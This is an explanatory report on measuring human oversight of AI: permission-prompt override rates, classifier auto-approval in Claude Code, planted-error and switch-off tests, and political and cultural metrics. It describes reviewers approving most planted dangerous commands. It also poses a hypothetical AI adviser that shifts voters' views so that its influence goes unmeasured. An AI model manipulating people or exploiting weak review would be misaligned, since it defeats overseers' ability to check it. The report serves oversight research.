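Developers do much of their supervising before and after an agent runs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. An override rate based on permission prompts would leave out most of this supervision, as well as the developers' shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it had passed its tests.

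### When the prompts disappear

By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still saw.

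Removing prompts can raise the override rate even when people examine the AI's actions no more carefully. If a developer sees 1,000 prompts and rejects 30, the rate is 3%. If she then tells the software to stop asking about 800 routine commands that she always approved, the same 30 rejections come from 200 prompts, and the rate is 15%.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though users could choose another setting. An automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. The software returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

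The change may well have made the tool safer. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. But manual approval provides little protection when people approve almost everything.

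Override rates from before and after August are not comparable, because the few prompts that remain mostly follow a block by the classifier and so differ from the ones users used to see. The classifier's own blocks can't replace the override rate as a measure of human oversight, because no person makes them. At Gusto, a company that uses the tool, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included such a block, and a chart of these blocks might look like a record of vigorous oversight.

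Analysts could still count interruptions, rejected plans and changes that users later undo. They could also record who writes the classifier's rules, since users can add actions it must never allow. When the override rate can no longer be calculated, Boudreaux's question about the scope of an AI's authority becomes more useful. A change of default, like a change to a company's permission list, shows that AI has gained authority to act without asking.

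### Telling good review from bad

Where people still review individual outputs, the simplest fact an office could add to each record is how long the review took. Ghanem suggests comparing the typical review time with the time allowed for the decision, which should itself be longer than a competent reviewer needs. It is also useful to compare the review time with the time the work requires. If a contract takes ten minutes to read and reviewers usually approve it in twenty seconds, they are not reading it. A long review time is less conclusive, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

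Asking reviewers for reasons helps if they explain approvals as well as rejections. Asking only those who disagree with the AI, as the Polish system did, discourages disagreement and leaves no information about the approvals. An office could pick a small random sample of approvals and ask what the reviewer checked. Ghanem proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The office could then see how often the two differed and how often the reviewer switched to the AI's judgement. In Office B, this would show whether reviewers were missing the errors or noticing them and approving anyway.

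The office should also calculate the rate separately for high-stakes and routine decisions. If reviewers reject 40% of 500 high-stakes recommendations and 1% of 9,500 routine ones, the overall rate is just under 3%, about the same as if they rejected 3% of each. The first pattern suggests that reviewers are concentrating on the high-stakes decisions, although it could also arise because those decisions are more difficult and the AI makes more mistakes on them.

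Later outcomes are the best evidence of why people overrule an AI less often. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which suggests that staff intervened less because there was less to correct, rather than because they had stopped paying attention. However, Claude also judged which tasks succeeded, which weakens this evidence.

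Faulty software usually fails soon enough for someone to notice. But a badly chosen supplier may take years to cause trouble, and nobody finds out how a rejected job applicant would have performed. An office that cannot wait for outcomes would have to test its reviewers on AI outputs it already knows are wrong.

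## What do planted errors and switch-off tests reveal?

An office's records show which AI recommendations its reviewers rejected, but not how many of the accepted ones were wrong. A planted-error test checks whether reviewers catch errors by placing a known one among the items they review. In a switch-off test, the office withdraws the AI for a time to see whether people can still do the task and take back decisions from it.

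The two offices each override about 3% of 10,000 recommendations, but Office A catches 90% of the AI's errors and Office B only 14%. If someone planted 100 wrong recommendations in each office, Office A would catch about 90 and Office B about 14. Even 20 would probably be enough to tell the offices apart.

The result also lets an office estimate how often its AI is wrong. If reviewers catch a share d of the planted errors and reject a share f of recommendations that the office knows to be good, the formula for the override rate gives:

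AI's error rate = (override rate − f) / (d − f)

For Office B, this is (2.95% − 1%) / (14% − 1%), or 15%. The estimate is sound only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the AI's own.

Krueger proposes this kind of test in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* to expose rubber-stamping. He calls it red-teaming the human overseer, after the staged attacks security teams use to find weaknesses in their own systems.

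### Fake threats in real luggage

The idea is older than airport security screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar operators and factory inspectors. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was about to introduce software that would put fictional guns and other threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags and record how screeners responded.

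Many airports now add fake threats to the X-ray images of bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The software was set to add a fake threat to about 3% of bags. When a screener pressed the button for a suspicious bag, the screen showed at once whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without it, so the test did not let a real threat through.

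The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items. Screeners who found more of the fake threats also did better in these 1,184 covert tests, so the fake-threat scores did reflect skill at finding real items. But the scores overstated that skill. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, while their hit rate for fake threats was higher and rose to around 90% over the four years. Some fake threats look artificial, and screeners may have come to recognise images they had seen before. An office that reused its planted errors would have the same problem.

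Buser and colleagues found that roughly separating better screeners from worse ones took about 100 fake threats per screener, and that justifying a consequence such as compulsory retraining took considerably more. A small office could not plant that many errors per reviewer. With 20 reviewers and five planted errors each, it could get a fair estimate of the share of errors caught by the whole office, but not by any one reviewer.

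Airports also use fake threats to keep screeners alert, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. For the same reason, reviewers could miss a larger share of errors as AI improves and makes fewer of them. This effect also means that planting errors changes what it measures, since reviewers who know that some items are fake will probably catch more real errors. That helps the office running the test, but it makes the office's score a poor guide to offices that never test.

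### One dangerous command

Anthropic used a planted error to test how carefully people review Claude Code's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

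The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automated check that Anthropic wanted to use instead blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures give the full comparison:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both people and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands the automated check missed, although people are often kept in a process to catch such misses.

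Anthropic's testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of early dangerous commands and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This decline may partly reflect who was still being tested, since people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study in which airport screeners began to catch a smaller share of threats after ten minutes when the workload was high.

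The 13.6% figure could be too low for ordinary developers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted everything. A developer with three months of work on the machine has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a developer who approves 97% of prompts during normal work.

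Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment in the post announcing that automatic approval would become the default. That interest may have affected what the company chose to report, though it does not make the count wrong. The post does not give the share of harmless commands that the automated check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the testers caught so few dangerous commands that only a very large flaw in the experiment would change the conclusion about human review. Even if real developers caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

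### Errors that look fine

Anyone who read Anthropic's planted command could see that it was dangerous. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted subtler errors. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a defect that the check missed, and participants had been warned that the check covered only basic functions.

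Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking how confident they were would not have revealed the problem. The share who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, which shows how much a catch rate depends on which errors testers plant.

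Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, testing reviewers once a year is unlikely to keep them alert until the next test.

Programming skill also seemed to matter. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Reviewers who lose the skill to do the work themselves may therefore also become less able to notice the AI's mistakes. A switch-off test can measure that skill directly.

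### What happens when the AI goes away

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021, on some days but not others. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in the field.

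If the software caused this, a few months of part-time use lowered veteran doctors' detection rate by about a fifth. But Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as would happen if those centres had had an unusually good autumn. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group. Still, the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

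When the AI was on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% that doctors had found before they had it, which makes the result harder to interpret. Perhaps the doctors had become worse and the AI only partly made up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the fall had nothing to do with skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal.

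*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian study that was closer to a true switch-off test. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

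| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors, who were still using AI on other days, may have suffered an effect that disappears once the AI is gone. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), a researcher on a Japanese study also reports no evidence of deskilling, but says the studies differ too much for definite conclusions.

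The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors even while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors improved with AI, but they were still learning, and the practice they gained between their first and last phases, on average 17 months apart, could have hidden a loss. A switch-off test is most informative when people do clearly better with the AI than they did without it, and when the test compares them with similar people who never had it.

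In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, against 74% for people who had worked alone. That gap was probably inflated, because the exclusion rules removed more weak participants from the group without AI. A second experiment with 585 people corrected this and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%.

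These people had not lost a skill, because ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. Those who worked alone had just practised on about a dozen problems, while most of the others said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. People who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and those who asked for hints solved 76%, though they had chosen how to use the AI. The experiments show that AI can displace practice and may make people give up sooner, but they don't show how ten years of displaced practice would affect a finance department.

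### Pilots who fly by hand

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer, mainly by telling pilots to practise flying by hand. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* describes a safety alert in which the FAA cited "an increase in manual handling errors" and encouraged pilots to fly manually when the workload is low. The FAA's *SAFO 17007* (2017) calls manual flight the foundation of other technical flying skills. Bloomberg (2022) reported that the FAA published extensive new training guidelines after a 2013 crash in San Francisco, in which confusion about automated controls contributed to three deaths.

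A NASA study found that cognitive skills, such as navigating and recognising failures, erode quickly without practice, according to a working group whose recommendations the FAA published. Writing a budget relies almost entirely on cognitive skills, so the town probably has more reason to worry than an airline does.

Regulators' advice does not guarantee that pilots get manual flying practice. The recommendations in *SIB 2013-05R1*, a bulletin from the European aviation regulator EASA, are not mandatory. In an industry survey cited in a paper for ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, 62% of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean said their airline did not allow unrestricted manual flying.

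### When a lost skill is a loss of control

Most sailors can no longer navigate by the stars, but few people would say they have lost control of their boats. A sailor with satellite positioning still chooses the port and would notice arriving at the wrong one. If one satellite system failed, there are others run by different governments. Losing the skill may still carry some risk, and the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks.

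The town is in a worse position. The councillors rely on the AI's draft to learn what the town can afford, so the AI could steer them to a wrong decision without their noticing. They also have no alternative to the AI. Losing a skill becomes a loss of control when people needed that skill to tell whether the AI was doing what they wanted, or to replace the AI if it wasn't, and no one else can do this for them.

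So not everyone needs to keep the skill. Ten towns could share one finance officer who writes a budget by hand every year, but each town might leave the other nine to pay her. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes an economic model with a similar problem. In the model, very accurate AI gives individuals less reason to learn things for themselves, although their learning maintains the knowledge everyone shares. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI can leave them worse off.

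### A drill for the town

Moon and Boudreaux call an organisation's ability to restore human decision-making its "reversibility capacity" and recommend benchmarking it. They say it requires expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure", which presumably includes the meetings and procedures through which people work out what they want. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux said that he and his colleagues were also developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

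The town's benchmark could be a drill. For four weeks in a quiet part of the year, three employees would try to write next year's budget without the AI system. They would also give up chatbots, so they couldn't just ask another AI. The payroll and tax software would stay on, because the drill is about who decides, not about arithmetic. The AI would still prepare its usual draft, and an outside accountant would keep it sealed, so the town would have a budget even if the employees failed.

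Halfway through, the council would ask for a substantial change, such as moving €500,000 from roads to buses. The accountant would give the AI the same request. This would show whether the employees could turn a new request into a workable budget, and whether the AI's draft changed as the council asked.

The town should decide in advance what counts as failure. Failure should include not producing a balanced budget, needing to switch the AI back on, and missing an error that the accountant considers serious. Slower work or a less polished document should not count, since a fallback only has to be good enough. If the employees are not finished after four weeks, the accountant should estimate how much longer they would need. A town that needs five months to recover but must adopt a budget within three has failed.

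The employees should also predict how they will do in the drill. If they expect to pass easily and then fail, they may have the hidden dependence that Margondai and colleagues call preference inversion. The town could announce that a drill will happen within the year without giving the date, so that nobody can prepare by hiring a retired finance officer the week before.

If the employees' time costs €15,000 and the accountant €10,000, the drill costs €25,000, or about 0.06% of a year's spending in a town with a budget of €40 million. Fixing what the drill reveals would cost more, because the town lacks a finance officer and someone would have to pay for one every year.

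In a hospital, most of the harm from a switch-off test could fall on patients. If AI accounts for the difference between the 25.3% and 22.4% detection rates in Poland, doctors would miss adenomas in about 29 more people if it were switched off for 1,000 colonoscopies. A hospital would do better to test its doctors on recorded examinations, even if they behave a little differently without a patient in the room.

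### What the tests miss

People can plant only the errors they think of. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that such tests will concentrate on failures that are expected and easy to define. Testers can try to cover agenda control by planting omissions, such as removing a strong supplier from the AI's shortlist to see whether the purchasing firm's buyer notices. But they could not do this with a supplier that nobody at the firm has heard of. As AI systems take on work that people understand less well, testers may also need AI to invent convincing errors, which would make the tests themselves dependent on AI.

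The same commenter points out that institutions can fail to act on what their reviewers see, because they fear liability or respond too slowly. The Polish job centre staff who worried about trouble with their supervisors might have recognised a planted error and approved it anyway. An office could check for this by asking reviewers in confidence afterwards. It could also check whether anyone corrects a planted error after a reviewer flags it. But reviewers may be more willing to reject an error if they suspect a test, because rejecting a planted error annoys nobody.

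A passed drill has a similar weakness, because it shows only that the employees could write a budget. The council might keep accepting drafts it disliked, rather than tell the employees to write their own, because taking the work back would be expensive and unpopular.

Nobody can run this kind of test on a whole society. Switching off AI across an economy for a month would do enormous damage if people depended on it, which is the case the test is supposed to detect. Testing institutions one at a time is safer, but it doesn't show whether they could all cope at once. A town that passes its drill does so while its bank, its electricity company and the national tax office are still using AI. If they all had to manage without it in the same month, they would be competing for the same few retired finance officers.

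## Do political outcomes still respond to citizens?

A town's government could pass its drill and still ignore residents. To learn whether the budget follows what residents want, we have to compare the two. Political scientists have done this for whole countries, mostly by comparing opinion polls with later policy. But the polls don't show why people want what they say they want, and long before AI, some researchers suspected that powerful groups could shape those wishes.

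### Power that its subjects do not see

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes described three dimensions of power. A coal company uses the first when it wins an open fight over a tax. It uses the second, agenda control, when it keeps the tax from coming up. *Lukes on power* (2010) explains that powerful people use the third when they get others to act willingly against their own basic interests. For example, residents might come to think that the company's low taxes are just how things are.

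The third dimension of power leaves no visible complaint, so from outside it looks like contentment or an adaptive preference. John Gaventa, a student of Lukes, tried to tell the difference in Clear Fork Valley, a poor Appalachian mining area where outside companies controlled the land and minerals. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1982), he asked why people in such an unequal place so rarely rebelled.

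Gaventa studied the history of an Appalachian valley and looked at what residents did when the companies' hold loosened. If they had been quiet because they were content, they should have stayed quiet. If they began making demands when this became safer or more promising, their earlier silence was probably an effect of power. Gaventa (2020), in *Beyond the Prepositions*, summarises the conclusion that, over time, elites won the decisions about resources, kept key issues off the agenda, and instilled a sense of powerlessness. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, adds that when activist researchers documented the region's unequal land ownership, two large community groups grew out of their work and went on to fight destructive mining and unequal taxes.

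This inference could be wrong, because organisers who arrive when elites lose power may bring new wishes, and the protests that follow would then be weak evidence of what people wanted before. The political scientist James Scott argued separately that Gaventa had underestimated the resistance that residents hid from researchers and elites. Gaventa calls this one of the most useful criticisms of the book, and has since described dozens of examples of organising that he had missed or that came later. Public silence can therefore also hide objections that people already hold.

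People can deliberately suspend an AI system's influence instead of waiting for it to weaken by accident. During the town's four-week drill, the council could invite residents to propose anything they liked and compare the proposals with those from ordinary years. If a proposal to sell the golf course appeared for the first time, the AI's drafts might have been keeping people from thinking of it. But wishes that formed over ten years may not change in four weeks.

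### Measuring responsiveness

Responsiveness is how far policy changes when citizens' preferences change. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, gives the standard model:

policy = α + β × preferences + error

When each case is a proposed policy, β measures how much the chance of adoption rises as public support rises, and α is the part of that chance that doesn't depend on support. A government that adopted 30% of proposals regardless of public support would have a β of 0, even if many of its laws were popular.

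The best-known study is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). It covers 1,779 proposed changes to American federal policy that national polls asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each, Gilens and Page estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, their proxy for economic elites. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the change happened within four years.

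Considered alone, support among middle-income citizens predicted whether a proposal was adopted, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page added support from the affluent and from interest groups to the model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two influences held neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many middle-income citizens supported it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five.

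Average citizens still got their way fairly often, because they usually agreed with the affluent. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". People in this position get what they want because someone else wants it too, and they would stop getting it if that person changed their mind. Comparing policy with opinion polls would not show whether people had influence or only agreed with those who did.

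The study's "elites" had household incomes of about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, well below those of the truly wealthy. Enns points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn about as much as this group did in 2022. Gilens and Page argue that the truly wealthy probably have even more influence, but they could not test this with their data. Their full model explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

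### Who wins when groups disagree

The preferences of middle-income and affluent people had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. When two groups nearly always want the same thing, it is hard to estimate which of them the government follows. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tested the method on simulated data with known coefficients. When the true coefficient for middle-income people was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it as practically zero in over 20% of trials. Gilens disputed the simulation in a published reply.

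Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* uses a simpler method, counting how often each group got its way when their majorities disagreed. Majorities of affluent and middle-income citizens agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, or 47%. Bashir reports the same figure and treats it as evidence against the claim that average citizens generally lose.

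However, a group can win half the time without having any influence. The middle-income majority opposed 107 of the 185 proposals on which it disagreed with the affluent, and favoured 78. Most proposals fail, and 67 of the majority's 87 wins were failures of proposals it opposed. The government adopted 60 of the 185. If it had drawn those 60 by lottery, the middle would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87, the reverse of what happened. Influence is easier to judge from how often each group got a change that the other opposed. The government adopted 37% of the proposals that only the affluent wanted and 26% of those that only the middle wanted, which suggests that the affluent had a real but modest advantage.

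Enns's newer criticism concerns a method that Gilens used in other work, which keeps only the proposals on which two groups' support differs by more than ten percentage points. This seems sensible, but it can hide responsiveness through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Here is an invented example:

| Which group likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Share adopted |
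|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 30% |
| The rich | 50% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 30% |

In each half of the table, 20 points more support among the poor raises the adoption rate by 10 points. But if each row has the same number of proposals and we combine the halves, 30% are adopted at every level of support among the poor, who then seem to have no influence.

The rich still have an advantage in this example. At 50% support among the poor, the proposals that the rich prefer pass twice as often. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) pressed Enns on this in a blog post about the paper. Enns replied that the gap is in α rather than β, so responsiveness does not differ, and that politicians are very unlikely to track which group likes a policy slightly more. Gelman answered that the general political picture may not change much. They agree that the data cannot measure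 the influence of the very rich.

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns found that even where the middle class and the affluent differed, policy ended up about where it would have if politicians had represented only the middle class. The affluent might therefore be the ones who get their way by coincidence. Enns's 2026 paper concludes that the data cannot show which income group the government responds to, but finds that policy does respond to the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups.

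Researchers have argued for two decades over one unusually good dataset. Ordinary Americans' influence on policy (β) now looks unlikely to be zero, but nobody can say how large it is. Separating citizens' influence from an AI adviser's will probably be harder, because a well-designed adviser would agree with the public most of the time.

### One hundred issues and an AI adviser

Suppose a government makes yes-or-no decisions on 100 issues, with an AI system advising it on each, and polls record what the majority of citizens wanted. Policy matches the majority on 80 issues. However, the majority and the AI agreed on 75 of the 100 issues, and the decisions on those 75 cannot show which of the two the government was following.

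| | Issues | Policy matches the majority | Policy matches the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority and adviser agree | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Majority and adviser differ | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| All issues | 100 | 80 | 95 |

On the 25 issues where they differed, policy followed the majority only 5 times, so most of the 80 matches may be representation by coincidence.

A match between an AI adviser's recommendations and a government's decisions doesn't prove that the adviser caused the decisions. If the AI usually recommends keeping current policy, and governments usually keep it, the two will often match even if no minister reads the advice. A finance ministry might also be persuading ministers to do the same things the AI recommends. To test whether the advice has an effect, the government could withhold it on a random half of its minor decisions and compare the results. Researchers could also look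 for issues on which public opinion changed while the advice stayed the same, and check whether policy changed.

The test fails more seriously if the adviser also shapes what the majority wants. Imagine that the same AI model answers voters' questions and helps them write to their representatives. Over a few years, it persuades the majority to adopt its position on 20 of the 25 disputed issues. Policy had followed the adviser on 16 of these and the majority on the other 4. The government changes no policies, yet policy now matches the majority on 92 issues instead of 80. Only five disputed issues are left, too few to support a firm conclusion.

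In the worst case, the 20 issues would be exactly those on which policy had followed the adviser. Policy would then match the majority on all 100 issues, including all five still in dispute. Responsiveness would look perfect, although no decision had changed.

Gilens and Page acknowledged that their results were less informative about the power to shape what the public wants. They argued that this power could not have greatly inflated their estimate of citizens' influence, because the estimate was already near zero. Researchers who found high responsiveness in a country where AI advisers were widely used could not make the same argument, because their estimate would not be near zero.

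To tell whether an AI has changed what citizens want, researchers would need a record of opinions from before its influence, or from people it had not reached. A survey could follow the same people for years and compare those who often discuss politics with a chatbot with those who never do. If only the first group moved towards the chatbot's positions, the researchers could compare policy with what people wanted before. But people choose whether to use chatbots, so the two groups may differ in other ways. People also sometimes change their minds because they have learned something true. If a chatbot correctly tells voters that a bridge is unsafe, their earlier opinion is a poor standard for judging policy.

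### Can people understand the law?

Kulveit and colleagues propose three kinds of political metric, without giving data for any of them. The first is the complexity of legislation, as a rough measure of whether people can still understand it. Complexity is easy to track because laws are public and anyone can count their words and cross-references. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) found that federal legislation in the United States and Germany had grown greatly in size and complexity over about 25 years. Nearly all of that growth came before language models, so a further rise would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

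Laws can also become simpler while legislators understand them less. A 40-page law on housing benefit might be replaced by a single sentence saying that an approved AI system will set each payment. The sentence would be easy to read, but nobody could work out from it what a family would receive. A better test of understanding would be to give legislators a few realistic cases before a vote and ask what the bill would do in each. If they could answer only by asking an AI, their understanding would depend on the system they are supposed to control.

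### How much of government uses AI?

The second metric is AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and the security services. Many figures are available, but most are counts of AI uses rather than measures of its effect on decisions. According to the Revolving Door Project's *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (2026), a newsletter from an advocacy group hostile to the Trump administration, 41 American federal departments and agencies reported 3,611 uses in 2025. A chatbot that answers tax questions and a tool that helps decide disability claims could each count as one use.

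The inventory also appears to be incomplete. The FBI's public list had 50 uses, but its chief AI officer told a conference that the bureau had 139. Some of the gap may come from secrecy rules or different ways of counting, but it is large enough to make a trend in the published totals unreliable. An agency that started disclosing more of its uses would appear to be handing over more to AI.

AI has written at least one law, and governments have planned to use it for other laws and regulations. In 2023, the Associated Press reported that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, had unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters before learning that ChatGPT had written it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to help write and amend laws. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft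 regulations with Google's Gemini. The evidence that politicians use AI to write speeches is more anecdotal. In 2025, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained in the House of Commons that colleagues were using ChatGPT, and pointed to the phrase "I rise to speak", but a phrase can also spread because politicians copy each other.

Knowing who wrote a law doesn't tell us who had influence over it. In Porto Alegre, a councillor decided that residents should not pay for stolen meters and asked ChatGPT to write a law saying so, so the aim was his. His colleagues had less influence because they approved the text without knowing that ChatGPT had written it, though councillors often vote for texts written by somebody else's staff. It would be more worrying if an official asked an AI which problems to legislate on and then took its first suggestion. A useful register would therefore record who chose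 the aim, who produced the options and what people changed. Chan and colleagues suggest similar survey questions for AI companies.

In courts and policing, it matters whether people can contest the decisions that affect them. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* describes COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending and informs sentencing in some American courts. Wisconsin's supreme court rejected a legal challenge to it, even though the court acknowledged that the tool was opaque. In Florida, police repeatedly visited residents whom software had flagged as likely offenders, until a lawsuit stopped the programme. Those residents could see the police visits, whereas a defendant who receives a longer sentence may not know how much the score contributed.

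### Do the old channels still work?

Kulveit and colleagues' third metric, the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms, comes closest to measuring influence, but it is also the slowest. Gilens and Page allow four years after a poll for a policy change to happen, so researchers using their method could not finish scoring a question from a December 2026 poll until December 2030. Their data end in 2002, so they cannot provide a recent baseline from before language models. They included many policies that Congress never seriously considered, which captures some of the influence people exert by keeping proposals off the agenda, but their method cannot score proposals that pollsters never asked about.

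Researchers could get faster results from public comments on proposed regulations by checking whether an agency changed its final rule in response to them. However, AI now affects both how people write comments and how agencies process them. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that officials have long treated a fluent, well-argued letter as a sign that someone cared enough to write it. With AI, such letters take almost no effort, so a flood of them may no longer reflect much public concern. The Revolving Door Project reports that federal agencies also use AI to sort and categorise the comments they receive. An agency could run a planted-error test on its own software by adding a few comments with new and serious objections to a copy of the file, then checking whether the summary included them.

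A reader commenting on Gelman's post suggests using referendums, particularly in Switzerland, where voters can overturn laws that parliament has passed. These votes record disagreement directly, without a pollster guessing which questions matter. If Swiss voters began to reject a larger share of laws drafted with AI's help than of other laws, that would be a sign that the drafting had moved away from what they wanted. Researchers would have to compare laws on similar subjects, since people mostly force votes on controversial laws. They would also need to know how many voters had asked a chatbot to explain the ballot.

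## How much of culture still comes from people?

Voters form their views partly from what they read, watch and talk about, so it matters how much of that still comes from people. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. To track human influence over it, they propose measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people, how common and deep relationships with AI are, and how AI changes the way culture passes between people. They also want tests of how well AI models can stir emotions, write persuasively or invent ideologies. These tests would measure AI's potential influence on culture, which may be very different from its influence so far.

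### Production, consumption and origin

The human share of culture can mean the share of what is produced, the share of what audiences consume, or the share of ideas that came from people. Suppose a local newspaper publishes 100 articles a week. AI writes 60 of them, mostly weather, match results and house prices, and these get 10% of the reading. Reporters write the other 40, but for 20 of those they asked an AI what to write about. The human share is then 40% of production and 90% of consumption. The share of articles that people thought of is between 20% and 80%, depending on how many of the AI's topics an editor chose.

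Kulveit and colleagues ask about "widely consumed" content, which in effect weights each item by its audience, much as a firm can weight its decisions by value. This keeps thousands of unread articles from distorting the figure, though the figure still doesn't show who had the ideas.

The French music streaming service Deezer was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gives almost 75,000 a day for April, and The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* gives around 10,000 a day about a year earlier. Yet AI tracks made up only 1–3% of streams on Deezer in both April and June.

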